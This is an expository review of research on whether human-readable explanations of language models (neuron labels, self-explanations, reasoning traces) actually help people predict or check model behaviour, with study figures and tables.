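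Because of the cost, researchers often use language models to make these predictions. In *C²R* (2026), three people took the same test of 30 language-model features as GPT-5-mini. The people and the model gave the same answer 97.3% of the time, and their scores had a correlation of 0.74. The 97.3% figure could be misleading, because two judges who both answer "no" most of the time will usually agree. Agreement also doesn't show that people understand the features, since a person and a language model can make the same mistakes.

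*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheaper way to test labels with people. Raters mark which images fit a label, and the researchers estimate how closely these marks correlate with the unit's activations across the whole collection. If the correlation is high, someone who knew only the label could predict the unit's behaviour fairly well.

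Most labels fit very few images, so even careful raters produce many false matches. Suppose a label fits 10 images out of 1,000. Oikarinen and colleagues found a 13% error rate in a trial. At that rate, a rater would correctly mark about 9 images and wrongly mark about 129. The researchers therefore use Bayes' rule to combine several people's ratings. If an image has a 1% chance of fitting the label before anyone rates it, one "yes" raises the chance to 6%, while a "yes" from all three of three raters raises it to 75%.

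They also show raters more of the images likely to affect the result, and correct for this uneven selection. Together, these changes cut the cost of a large comparison from an estimated $108,000 to $720. The method that produced the best labels overall describes a unit as a weighted mixture of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". This can cover more of a unit's behaviour than a single phrase, but the study didn't test how easily people can use a mixture.

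### Turning internal activity into sentences

A label describes a feature in general, but an overseer may want to know what happens inside a model as it answers a particular question. In December 2025, Anthropic published work on Activation Oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language.

Fluent answers like these may be rated as clear without being informative. As with placebic explanations, researchers could check this by giving a comparison group a description of the model's activity on a different question. If that group predicted the model's next answer as well as the group given the matching description, the matching description would have added nothing useful for that task.

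### Predicting a model from its own explanation

When a language model explains an answer, people may expect it to apply the same reasoning to similar questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this expectation into a test of *counterfactual simulatability*:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer. For example, it says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly.
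2. A language model writes related questions, such as "Can penguins fly?"
3. People decide what answer the explanation implies for each new question. They set the question aside if it implies none.
4. The researchers ask the original model the new questions and compare its answers with the implied ones.

The test produces two scores:

precision = implied answers that match the model's answers / all implied answers

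generality = 1 − average similarity between the questions with implied answers

Suppose the new questions are whether penguins, sparrows and ostriches can fly. The explanation implies "yes" to all three, but the model answers "yes" only for sparrows, so precision is 1/3. One way to measure similarity is the intersection over union (IoU) of the words in two questions. If we ignore "can", each pair of questions shares one word ("fly") out of three, so the IoU is 1/3 and generality is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. An explanation with high generality applies to varied questions, but it may still leave out some of the model's reasons.

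Chen and colleagues tested explanations on yes-or-no general knowledge questions. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. It made no clear difference whether the model wrote out its reasoning before answering or explained the answer afterwards.

In one case, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork. Readers would expect it to say that pork belly was also hard to find, but it said it wasn't. The explanation sounded reasonable but misled people about how the model would answer.

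Among explanations of the same question, an explanation's precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found it. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38, so noisy ratings don't fully account for this result. Training a model to write explanations people like might therefore not make the model any easier to predict.

### How much does the explanation add?

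Chen and colleagues' precision scores don't show how much the explanations helped, because people may be able to predict many of the answers without them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers with and without its explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
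| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Participants' confidence rose much more than their accuracy. They gave about 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. According to their written reasons, some participants succeeded by finding a rule in the explanation and applying it to the new question. Others changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that didn't determine the model's answer.

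Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models, whose accuracy rose by about 15 and 31 percentage points on average. The language models could decline to guess, so part of this gain may have come from attempting more questions. On the questions that people also answered, a language model made the same prediction as a person only about 60% of the time.

This matters for interpreting the more positive results in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which used only language models to make predictions. The researchers tested explanations by 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases. For example, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained why, and the predictors then predicted its decision about a similar patient. The researchers took most of the cases from real datasets and let the two in each pair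 differ in at most two respects, which avoids unrealistic cases.

They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations achieved:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the normalised gain is 0.04/0.20, or 20%. Mayne and colleagues found gains between 11% and 37%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the errors. A model's own explanations helped more than those from a different model that had given the same answer. This is evidence that a model's explanations contain some information about it that an outside observer would lack.

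However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

One mismatch doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests should allow for this. If a model approves the same loan application in six runs out of ten, researchers need to compare its explanation with all ten decisions. Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer for each case.

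The test is also harder to apply to longer answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends it to news summaries and medical advice. If a model explains that a summary should include the key event, readers can predict that its summary of an article about the Paris Olympics opening ceremony will mention the ceremony. They can't predict the exact words, so researchers have to compare the content instead.

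### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write a reasoning trace, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Developers introduced these traces mainly to improve the models' answers, but people also read them as explanations.

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people to rate reasoning about when events in someone's life overlapped. Each person saw five examples of one of four types: raw traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, short summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, and correct traces that a program built from the relevant facts.

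| Rating (1 to 5) | Raw trace | Summary | Later explanation | Program-built trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| The task was mentally demanding | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

People found the raw traces hardest to follow. But when the researchers trained four smaller language models on each type, three were most accurate after training on the raw traces. Reasoning that is useful for training a model can therefore be hard for people to follow.

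People rated the summaries as having fewer gaps than the full traces, even though the researchers had asked for summaries of under 100 words, which probably left out many steps. Readers seem to have judged how smoothly the text read rather than how much of the reasoning it covered. Nobody had to answer questions about the reasoning, so the study measured only perceived understanding.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether people could find mistakes. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and kept only problems it solved correctly in all six. They then inserted one error into some of the reasoning traces. Fifty people recruited through university classes looked for errors and later chose their favourite format.

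| Format | Preferred overall | Saw an error in a correct trace | Found the inserted error | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 |
| Simple step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |
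| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 |

The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was one of the worst for helping people find errors. Simple step-by-step reasoning was the best, and people also rated it the easiest to understand. But overall, ratings of ease did not reliably predict how well people found errors. The format that split the problem into a series of smaller ones had the second-lowest rating for ease and the second-highest score for finding errors.

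Lim and colleagues emphasise that people's preferred formats led to more false alarms. The evidence is weak, because each person saw each format only once in this task, either with or without an error, so a rate of 7.7% could be 2 people out of 26, and 20.8% could be 5 out of 24. The formats differed much more in how often people found errors, but that comparison isn't perfectly fair, because for factual problems the researchers inserted errors into only two of the formats, the series of smaller problems and the general template.

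People also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the six formats, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Dividing the reasoning into labelled parts did not make the important step more obvious.

Neither study asked people to predict the model's answer to a new question. Finding an error in a trace shows that someone has followed the written reasoning, but the model's answer may not depend on the faulty step. Researchers could check this by correcting that step, having the model continue from there, and seeing whether its answer changes.
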